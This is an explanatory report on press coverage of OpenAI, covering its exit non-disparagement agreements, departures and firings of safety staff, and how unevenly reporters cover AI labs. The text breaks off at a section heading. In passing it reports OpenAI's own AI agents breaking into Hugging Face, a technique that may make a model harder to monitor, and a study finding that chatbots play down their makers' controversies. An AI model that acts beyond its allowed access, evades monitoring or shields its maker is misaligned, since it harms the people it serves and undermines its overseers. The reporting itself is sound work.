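On these made-up numbers, Ana should refuse only if her freedom to criticise OpenAI is worth more than $650,000 to her. Most of the expected loss comes from the risk of being excluded from tender offers. If OpenAI promised never to cancel anyone's units but said nothing about tender offers, refusing would still cost her $450,000 on average.

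If OpenAI had instead offered Ana $50,000 in severance pay, refusing would have cost her that amount, which a well-paid engineer can afford. Piper told McKenzie that many former employees would probably have turned down severance, since they could easily find new jobs, but felt very differently about losing millions of dollars they already regarded as their own.

Ana's guesses would also be poor. Former colleagues who had signed could not tell her about the terms, and a week is little time to find a lawyer who understands private-company equity. OpenAI says that it never cancelled anyone's vested units, including those of people who refused to sign. If it would also have let Ana sell hers, refusing would have cost her nothing, but she could not have known that. Piper argues that society benefits when former employees are free to criticise a company, and neither Ana's calculation nor a private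 bargain between her and OpenAI takes account of that benefit.

### How Piper got the story

Piper had covered OpenAI since 2018 for Future Perfect, a section of Vox that began with grant funding. Other journalists told her that OpenAI's talk of benefiting humanity was ordinary corporate hype. She took that talk seriously, and says this made her scrutinise OpenAI more closely than other technology companies.

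She had heard rumours of a non-disparagement agreement years earlier, but she learned only in 2024, when she began to investigate, that OpenAI was using vested equity to get people to sign it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring and refused to sign, was one of the people who shared details with her.

Some of her best evidence came from emails between departing employees and OpenAI's HR staff. When HR suggested a phone call, some employees asked for written answers instead. They listed the clauses they objected to and offered to sign a version without them. This gave them a written record of the company's pressure.

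In one of these emails, which Vox later quoted, an OpenAI representative told an employee who had asked for two more weeks that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and added that the company was doing things "by the book". Piper checked that claim with four experts in employment and labour law. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

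Before publishing, Piper asked OpenAI for comment. She told the company exactly what she was going to report, though some reporters keep such requests vague to avoid revealing what they have. She said that employees would lose vested equity unless they signed a secret non-disparagement agreement, and asked to see the document. OpenAI didn't reply. Piper thinks she would more likely have received an off-the-record answer five years earlier, and that OpenAI could have corrected the policy before the story ran. Only Piper has described this exchange, but OpenAI soon conceded the substance of her claims.

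The second article grew out of OpenAI's dispute with a former employee who had turned down the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his units and instead wrote that people who did not sign "will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". It cited the holding company's agreement as its authority.

Piper read the agreement and found that it did seem to give the company these powers. Altman had signed it three times. She messaged her boss on a Sunday night to ask for a call. OpenAI had cited the agreement because the former employee resisted, and it later embarrassed Altman more than any other document.

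### From 17 to 23 May 2024

The first article appeared on the Friday of the week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, and people were speculating about why they left, but hardly any former employees were talking. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, offered an explanation for the silence. She had seen the exit agreement, which forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. According to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it.

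Altman replied on social media the next day, 18 May. He wrote that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and that OpenAI would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said he had not known about it, and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. He added that the company was already changing its paperwork. Any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him, he wrote, which meant that people who wanted to be free of the promise had to raise it with the head of the company they might want to criticise.

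Vox published Piper's second article on Wednesday 22 May, a week before its parent company announced a licensing deal with OpenAI. By then she had received hundreds of pages of documents, and Vox reproduced the most important ones. That evening it added a longer statement from OpenAI, which went well beyond Altman's offer. The company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and would itself contact former employees to release them from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

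In a mutual agreement, each side promises not to criticise the other. Senior people have more power to negotiate one, and Piper has said that the exception for mutual agreements covered Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic. These were some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI worked, and they might have preferred to keep their agreements, since OpenAI's promise protected them too. A court can still make them testify, and Sutskever did so in 2025.

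OpenAI sent the messages on Thursday 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was releasing a majority of past employees from non-disparagement clauses. OpenAI told them in the message that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. The same day, Vox added three versions of the exit documents to its article.

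### How complete was the release?

OpenAI did not send all former employees the same message. One reported that OpenAI had released them only from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" in the agreement. (A non-solicitation provision typically stops someone from recruiting former colleagues.) In other emails, quoted in the discussion under the LessWrong post, the company wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. The signatory at METR wondered whether an email had any legal force, because the contract said that both sides had to sign any change to it.

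The secrecy clause also made the extent of the release hard to measure. One former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to announce the news but realised that doing so would reveal that the agreement existed, which was still secret. They waited until HR gave them permission to mention it. Others may have stayed silent for the same reason.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported being released by around the start of June. The figure of 500 is a rough upper estimate based on an incomplete list of former staff. Some people on such a list never had vested equity, and several had not signed. Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, for example, either declined the agreement or never received one. Those who did sign were not all under the same pressure. The employee from 2017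 had no equity to lose, since OpenAI was then only a nonprofit.

Piper was confident that the release was broad. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before it all told her afterwards that OpenAI had released them, and many others confirmed the same. She had heard from nobody the company had left out, apart from people with mutual agreements. Former employees who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but the ones she knew of could get a release by asking HR. Her sources were not a random sample, but they are better evidence than a count of public announcements, because most people don't want to join a public controversy about a former employer.

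OpenAI was less clear about tender offers. When Vox asked whether it had shut anyone out of a sale or planned to, a spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This covered people who joined competitors, but the spokesperson did not say whether someone who refused to sign could sell. OpenAI had not yet promised not to exclude anyone for refusing to sign or for criticising the company, and Piper called on it to do so in her second article.

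The gap also matters for OpenAI's main defence, that it never took back anyone's equity. Nobody has produced a case in which OpenAI cancelled vested units, and the denial may well be true. But a threat can work without being carried out, and Vox reported that most of the departing employees who faced this one gave in. OpenAI could also have kept a critic out of every tender offer, and its denial would still be true.

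### What did the executives know?

In his apology, Altman wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message that leaked to Vox that the provision had been in place since 2019, that "the team did catch this ~month ago", and that he was to blame for how long it had lasted. The documents that Piper obtained carry the signatures of both men and two other executives.

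| Document | Signed by | Relevant terms |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for the holding company, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Units vanish without a release within 60 days; the company can cancel a dismissed employee's units and decides who may sell |
| Exit letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people | The leaver must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units |
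| General release | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Lifelong non-disparagement and secrecy in return for units already vested |

Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know". Piper was more careful and wrote that they complicated the executives' claims, which is all the signatures can support. Altman's signature proves that he approved the agreement but not that he read every clause, and chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. The agreement was also separate from the exit letter that departing employees received. Vox reported Altman's signature only on the agreement, which gave OpenAI its powers, while other executives had signed the papers that used those powers as a threat. He could have known about the powers without knowing how HR was using them.

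But Altman's apology did not make that distinction. He wrote that a provision about cancelling equity should never have been in "any documents or communication", yet he had signed a document containing one thirteen months earlier. By Benton-Hayes's account, the clause was unusual enough that a chief executive might have been expected to notice it. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and whether his public statements contradicted his signature. The company did not directly answer the first question or respond to the second. Kwon said in a statement that OpenAI was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem.

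Kwon's own claim is harder to reconcile with the evidence. The exit letter states the condition in one plain sentence above his signature, and HR staff were repeating it in emails to departing employees that spring. He may have signed a standard letter without considering what it meant for the people who received it. Even so, the company was slow to act on what his team had noticed. Piper found the old language in papers dated as late as 29 April 2024, less than three weeks before her first article and around the time Kwon says his team caught the problem.

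In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, made the most direct accusation. In a declaration submitted in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, he stated that Altman had lied directly to employees about how much he knew about the non-disparagement agreements and how involved he was in them. Markov made the statement under penalty of perjury, but he works for Anthropic, a competitor, and could only infer what Altman knew. His declaration shows that at least one employee did not believe Altman's denial, which is weaker evidence than a record of Altman discussing the clauses.

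The dispute remains open. Reporters have established that four senior executives signed documents containing the terms or the powers behind them, and Altman concedes that he should have known. Emails or drafts from early 2023 might show whether anyone explained the cancellation clauses to him before he signed.

### Why Piper could prove it on paper

Employees who leave a lab usually lose their evidence because they hand back their laptops, lose access to company email and messaging, and are contractually obliged to return confidential material. McKenzie points out that the company can end up as the only holder of the records in a dispute. The exit agreements were an exception because OpenAI sent them to people who were leaving. Many former employees had nearly identical documents, so Piper could compare them.

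The allegation was also about wording, so Piper needed only the sentence containing the threat to show that OpenAI had threatened to take vested equity. Showing that Altman misquoted Tasha McCauley to his fellow directors in 2023 would be harder, because a reporter would need a reliable record of at least two private conversations. Once Vox had published the contracts, readers could check Piper's description for themselves, and OpenAI apologised for the terms instead of disputing that they were real.

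The secrecy clause also had a practical weakness, because OpenAI had to show departing employees the contract before they promised to keep it secret. Those who refused to sign never made that promise, though their earlier confidentiality agreements may have covered the contract.

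## What has reporting on safety staff departures shown?

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in the same week that Vox exposed the exit agreements, and reporters have covered the departures of its safety staff since. They have established that OpenAI broke up at least three groups working on safety or its mission between 2024 and 2026, and that the people who led those groups have all left. Reporters have found much less evidence about whether the company's safety work got worse.

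### The Superalignment team and its computing power

Sutskever and Leike ran the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Leike gave his reasons for resigning in a series of posts on 17 May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes" had taken second place to "shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted "shiny products" in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI dissolved the team that week and gave its work to other research groups.

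When OpenAI announced the team, it publicly promised the group 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. A few days after Leike's posts, Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. The report relied on unnamed sources, with some support from Leike.

The promise was also vague. OpenAI did not say how much computing power it had secured, or how quickly the team would get its share. If the company had meant to spread the 20% evenly over four years, the team would have been due about a fifth of it by May 2024, or roughly 4% of the total computing power. OpenAI has not published usage figures, so outsiders can't tell how far short the team fell.

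Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her departure on 22 May. She suggested that OpenAI was dividing the people who raised concerns, but said that many colleagues were still working on policy and ethics. Goldman (2024) estimated in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that many dozens of employees still worked on AI safety. A good deal of safety work therefore continued at OpenAI after Superalignment ended.

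### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI labs, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat printed the full text. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. They asked the labs to make four promises:

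- not to use contracts to stop people from criticising a company over risks
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The letter described no particular incident, so reporters could not check whether OpenAI had done anything dangerous. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed what the letter left out and compared its signatories with safety staff at Meta, Google and Twitter. The column argued that executives at those companies hired idealistic people to build safeguards, then gradually lost interest in the work. Some of the staff then spoke out, and the companies reorganised their teams.

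OpenAI answered that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". It pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In a letter released by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators later asked the company for details, including whether it protects its own whistleblowers from retaliation, as it requires its suppliers to do.

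William Saunders, a former Superalignment researcher who had signed the letter, told a Senate committee in September 2024 that he had resigned because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI", or artificial general intelligence (Saunders, 2024). His testimony is good evidence of why he left, and he knew the team's work at first hand. But nobody could confirm his prediction about OpenAI's future behavior at the time.

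### How OpenAI reorganised its other safety groups

Reporters have often said that one safety team after another then disappeared. The teams had quite different jobs, and OpenAI disputes the account of one of them.

| Group | Its job | What happened | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling much more capable AI | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 | OpenAI confirmed it |
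| AGI Readiness | Judging whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 | Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced it |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | OpenAI moved its seven staff to other teams by February 2026 | A Platformer exclusive |
| Safety Systems | Testing models and building safeguards | OpenAI merged safety with research in July 2026 | An OpenAI executive discussed it on the record |
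| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | OpenAI divided its work by subject in July 2026 | A Financial Times report; OpenAI denies disbanding the team |

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, added Brundage to the list of departures. Brundage's explanation was fairly friendly. He wanted to publish more freely, thought he would have more influence at a nonprofit, and said OpenAI had offered to support the work. Rosie Campbell, a researcher who resigned soon afterwards, was more critical. In a message quoted in Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*, she also regretted "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture". Neither accused the company of a specific safety failure.

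According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Altman created the Mission Alignment team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Gizmodo thought the team seemed to be the successor to Superalignment, but given its purpose, moving seven people out of it reveals little about OpenAI's technical research. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned about five months later.

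Four days after Achiam resigned, news broke that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. Mark Chen, the research chief, told Wired that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". Gizmodo compared the job of safety chief to drumming for Spinal Tap, a fictional band that keeps losing its drummers, but conceded that it had no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products sooner.

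Reporting on OpenAI's Preparedness team led to a dispute over the word "disbanded." In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, and The Next Web repeated this in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without asking OpenAI for comment. OpenAI then told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have sought comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

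Both sides agree that senior staff in other teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk. The Next Web worried that no single team could now see all the risks together, but it also gave the case for the change, which is that people may ignore warnings filed with a central risk team, while specialists who sit with the engineers may catch problems sooner. Somebody at OpenAI evidently still had the authority to slow work on a model after the reported break-up. Days later, in early August, the company did so with its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold OpenAI calls critical.

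### The firings of October 2026

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers who had worked on the company's investigation of how its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

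The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. Its unnamed sources said OpenAI had fired the researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but it did not identify the information or the organisation.

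Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers, and promised to demand answers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, on why the law probably would not treat the fired staff as whistleblowers. California protects whistleblowers from being fired only when they disclose information to the government or law enforcement, or within their own company, and not when they disclose it to private groups or the press. Bullock knew of no law that covered sharing information with an outside safety organisation, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not say that OpenAI had been right to fire the staff, because he didn't know what they had shared.

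The signatories of the 2024 letter had wanted companies to fill part of this gap voluntarily. But their fourth request covered people who went public after other channels had failed, whereas the researchers fired in 2026 said that working with outsiders was part of their jobs.

**The researchers' letter.** On 8 October the three published a four-page reply addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model might make it harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They then answered for each person:

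- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on outside contacts as they then stood. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and the company was still writing its rules while it was going on.
- Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep AI systems easy to monitor. He had discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
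- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The letter also mentioned a rumour that a board-level memo had been shared. The three said OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors continuing access, to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

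Each of them also posted a separate account, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) summarised all of them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

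Wang's account does not fit the first reports. She says OpenAI told her it fired her over an executive's email. If so, the complaint was about what she had read rather than what she had given to outsiders. Nolan quoted one version of OpenAI's statement that referred to policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, which would cover her case. The Journal's sources may have combined three separate complaints into one.

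**OpenAI's reply.** On 9 October the company posted that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). It said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no specific reasons (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and did not link the firings to METR. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in the meeting. The company gave him the reason only verbally, so he has no letter or email to show reporters.

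**What remains unknown.** The public still does not know what information, if any, the three handled improperly, or who received it. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still developing the relevant ones. Comparing dated copies of the rules with Korbak's messages to METR would show which account is closer to the truth. By early December 2026, neither side appeared to have published the rules or the messages, or to have added much to what it had said in October.

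OpenAI had fired a safety researcher in a similar dispute before. In April 2024, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, and that he had refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter calling for the board to resign. thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, stressed that this was only Aschenbrenner's side, although OpenAI had not answered it more than a week later. Both disputes were about what safety staff may show to outside experts, and in both the person who was fired gave a detailed account while the company gave only a general one.

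### A resignation with details in it

Two days after the firings became public, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson argued that the time for this was over, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

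Robinson's essay gave reporters more to check than most resignation statements. The Chinese site Wallstreetcn relayed several of his claims in an otherwise sensational account. Robinson said he had led the drafting of OpenAI's current rules for assessing dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 model releases. In three and a half years, he said, he had never knowingly met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also described a training run that staff stopped by hand two and a half hours after a monitoring system raised the alarm. That figure could be checked against OpenAI's logs, unlike a claim that safety had taken second place to products.

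### What does a departure prove?

One reason to treat these departures as evidence of weak safety work is that safety researchers see test results and internal arguments that outsiders don't. Saunders, Leike and Robinson all said they left because of OpenAI's conduct. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his equity to speak out when he refused to sign the exit agreement, so he probably meant what he said. People who left different jobs at different times also made a similar complaint, that the company was moving faster than its safeguards.

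Some people who stayed were worried too. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading labs signed an open letter calling for the ability to pace the development of AI (thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). According to the fired researchers, 394 of them worked at OpenAI. This makes it harder to dismiss those who left as a disgruntled minority. But the letter concerned the whole industry's pace, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's own safety teams were failing.

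How much a resignation should change a reader's mind depends on how often people leave labs that take safety seriously. Suppose that in a given year a careless lab has a 60% chance of losing a senior safety researcher in public, and a careful lab has a 40% chance. A reader who thought OpenAI equally likely to be either should then raise the probability that it is careless from 50% to 60%:

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60

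If a careful lab had only a 10% chance of such a loss, the same resignation would raise the probability to about 86%:

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86

These percentages are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. A second resignation adds less evidence than the first if both people left for the same reason, such as their team losing its leader.

Departures seem common across the industry. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. One of them was Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, a company with a reputation for taking safety seriously. He warned in his letter that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard for an organisation to act on its principles (10News). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, not over neglect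 of catastrophic risks. People with no safety role were also leaving OpenAI. The Next Web cites a count of 12 executives who had left by August 2026, and at least seven researchers had gone to Meta the year before.

Competitors also give safety researchers good reasons to move. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* traced where some of them went. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and six months later joined Thinking Machines, the start-up founded by Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, another safety leader, also went there. A new company can offer a large stake and a senior title, and a researcher who accepts may still have sincere doubts about the old employer. OpenAI also gains people from its competitors. Fortune (2026) reported a wave of defections from Thinking Machines, some to OpenAI, and OpenAI hired Dylan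 Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. Reporters rarely learn what a departing researcher was offered, so they can't tell how much pay influenced the decision and how much principle did.

Reporters also hear mainly from people who want to talk. A researcher who leaves satisfied, or just tired, seldom writes an essay about it, and an editor would have little reason to publish one. Until May 2024, the exit agreements had the opposite effect, because they discouraged former employees from criticizing the company. Some of the later growth in public criticism must reflect their new freedom to speak, so readers cannot treat it as a measure of how conditions inside the company changed.

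The best-known figure for the scale of the departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He no longer worked there, so the numbers are a well-informed estimate, and he could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. If the numbers are right, the group lost nearly half its members within months. At an ordinary turnover of, say, 15% a year, it would have lost four or five people in a full year.

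Even that comparison leaves out new recruits and people who moved to safety work elsewhere in the company. To judge whether OpenAI was losing safety staff unusually fast, a reporter would need to know how many people were in each safety team at the start of a year and how many left or joined during it. The reporter would also need the same figures for OpenAI's product teams and for the safety teams at Anthropic, Google and Meta, but none of the four companies publishes them.

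## How concentrated is press attention, and why?

OpenAI receives more press coverage than any other AI lab, and most of the rest goes to a few large competitors. Anthropic was far behind in 2025 but came close to OpenAI in the first half of 2026. These comparisons are based on counts of all coverage. Nobody seems to have counted investigations separately, so it is harder to say how unevenly reporters investigate the labs.

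### Two ways of counting

CARMA, a media-monitoring firm, studied 12,000 articles about AI published in 2025 by 500 leading outlets in 37 markets, according to its *Hype, hope or harm?*. OpenAI had 22% of the coverage of individual companies and Anthropic had 4%, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*.

The gap between their products was wider. ChatGPT featured in 36% of all coverage and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in 4%. DeepSeek, the chatbot from the Chinese lab of the same name, came second with 19%, ahead of Google's Gemini with 11%. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage, Elon Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%.

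Finke and Casper (2026) counted coverage in *Corporate Loyalty* because they needed negative news stories to test whether chatbots play down their makers' controversies. They found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI do. To collect the stories, they searched the New York Times archive from April 2024 to April 2026 for articles tagged with AI or certain companies. They also took the 30 most popular links each day on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and kept those that matched a list of AI keywords.

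The two searches produced 5,653 items. Google's AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified each item by the company it was mainly about and scored, from 0 to 10, how badly the item might damage that company's reputation. The results list 2,605 items about eight companies, and each company's share is its count divided by that total.

| Company | Items | Share of the 2,605 | Average reputational risk |
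|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 775 | 29.8% | 3.7 |
| Google | 755 | 29.0% | 3.9 |
| Meta | 419 | 16.1% | 5.0 |
| Anthropic | 405 | 15.5% | 2.9 |
| xAI | 99 | 3.8% | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek | 99 | 3.8% | 2.5 |
| Mistral | 28 | 1.1% | 0.5 |
| Alibaba | 25 | 1.0% | 1.5 |

The first four companies account for 2,354 items, or about 90%. Competition regulators often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' shares, which here gives about 0.226. Dividing 1 by that figure gives 4.4, so attention was about as concentrated as if four or five companies had shared it equally.

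Finke and Casper's table lists 28 items about the French lab Mistral, but their text gives 40 and also mentions 14 about Z.ai and 13 about Moonshot, two Chinese labs. Using the higher figure for Mistral and adding the two Chinese labs would still leave the top four with 89% of the items.

A larger problem is that the newspaper's tags for Google and Meta cover everything they do, so the search could pick up articles about Google's search engine or Facebook. The list had no tag for Alibaba or Musk's AI company, xAI, so articles about them were included only if they carried another tag on the list. Excluding Google, Meta and Alibaba, all large companies with other products, leaves 1,406 items. OpenAI accounts for 55% of these and Anthropic for 29%.

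Anthropic and OpenAI earn 89% of AI start-up revenue, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, and account for 84% of the 1,406 items of coverage. The two percentages cover different sets of companies, but they suggest that coverage roughly follows commercial success. That may be sensible for business news, but a lab with few customers can still train a dangerous model or mistreat its staff.

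### Fewer stories, but worse ones

xAI had about an eighth as many items as OpenAI, but they were on average more damaging (a risk score of 6.0 against 3.7) and more controversial (6.8 against 3.9). Using a different method, CARMA found a similar pattern in its study of early 2026, with xAI having a noticeably higher proportion of negative coverage, driven by controversies over its chatbot Grok, regulation and Musk.

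A company's average depends on its mix of stories, so the scores do not show that xAI behaves worse than OpenAI or that reporters investigate it more thoroughly. Coverage of product launches lowers OpenAI's average, while a company that journalists notice mainly during scandals will have a high one. For example, OpenAI's average of 3.7 could come from 300 damaging items that scored 7 each and 475 milder ones that scored about 1.6. OpenAI would then have three times as many damaging items as xAI had items in total.

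A Google model also scored the stories about Google. Finke and Casper checked whether AI judges favoured their own makers when grading chatbots' answers and found no sign of it. They did not run the same check on the scores for news stories.

### What the counts leave out

More than half of the items that Finke and Casper collected came from Hacker News, whose users vote for links that interest programmers, especially new products and tools. Many of the links lead to blogs or company announcements rather than journalism. One of the negative items about Anthropic was a blog post by a customer who had waited more than a month for the company to fix a billing problem, and it counts as much as a New York Times article that took months to report.

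Much of the best reporting on OpenAI appeared in Vox, The Wall Street Journal and The New Yorker rather than The New York Times, so it could enter this count only if Hacker News users voted for it. Finke and Casper also asked four experts on AI policy and journalism to suggest controversies they might have overlooked. The experts' 41 suggestions yielded 17 stories that the automated selection had not included.

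The selection worked especially badly for Chinese companies. It found only ten suitable negative stories about DeepSeek and two about Alibaba, so the researchers added fifteen by hand. An American newspaper and an English-language forum are poor places to look for Chinese reporting, and a low count for Alibaba may say more about the sources than about the company. (What reporters miss at such companies is a separate question from how often they write about them.)

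CARMA covers far more outlets and countries, but it also counts coverage of chip-makers and cloud companies. Its 22% for OpenAI is therefore a share of a larger total and is not directly comparable with Finke and Casper's 30%. Neither source separates investigations from other coverage, which would require reading and classifying every article.

### Anthropic's rise in 2026

CARMA repeated its study for January to June 2026, with 6,006 articles from 45 markets. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, reports that Anthropic's share of company coverage rose from 4% to 17%. OpenAI's share barely changed, at 21%, and Google's was 16%. Amodei's share of the coverage of AI leaders also rose from 4% to 17%. The eight extra markets may account for some of the change, but could hardly explain a fourfold increase.

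These shares are more comparable with the earlier table if companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple are left out and Google DeepMind is counted as part of Google. The remaining labs had 69% of all the coverage. OpenAI's 21% of the total is 30% of the labs' coverage, almost exactly its share in the earlier table. Anthropic and Google each had 25% of the labs' coverage, so the three companies together had about 80%. Anthropic had joined the most heavily covered companies, but the smaller labs still received little attention. DeepSeek and Alibaba each had only 2% of the original total, and Mistral did not make CARMA's list of 15 companies.

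Australian figures date the change to February 2026. For most of 2025, ChatGPT appeared in around 2,500 online news articles a month and Claude in roughly 700, according to Medianet's *I switched from ChatGPT to Claude. The data tells me exactly why* (2026). In February 2026 Claude's count rose to 2,236, against 2,820 for ChatGPT, and in March and April it was above 80% of ChatGPT's total. Medianet sells media monitoring, and the marketing specialist who wrote the article had just switched to Claude, but neither fact gives her an obvious reason to misstate the counts.

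Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advert that mocked OpenAI's plan to put adverts in ChatGPT, and Altman publicly called Anthropic's advert dishonest. Two weeks later, Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon became major news. The Pentagon appeared in 16.7% of the Claude stories that Medianet counted. Sanchis also attributes Anthropic's rise to its clashes with the US government over export controls and the military use of AI.

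Much of the new coverage therefore concerned public events. Reporters may also have investigated Anthropic more closely, since a company in the news attracts more reporters and its staff have more reasons to talk. But the counts don't measure how closely reporters investigated, and one advertisement can generate hundreds of articles that reveal nothing about how a company works.

### Why reporters keep returning to OpenAI

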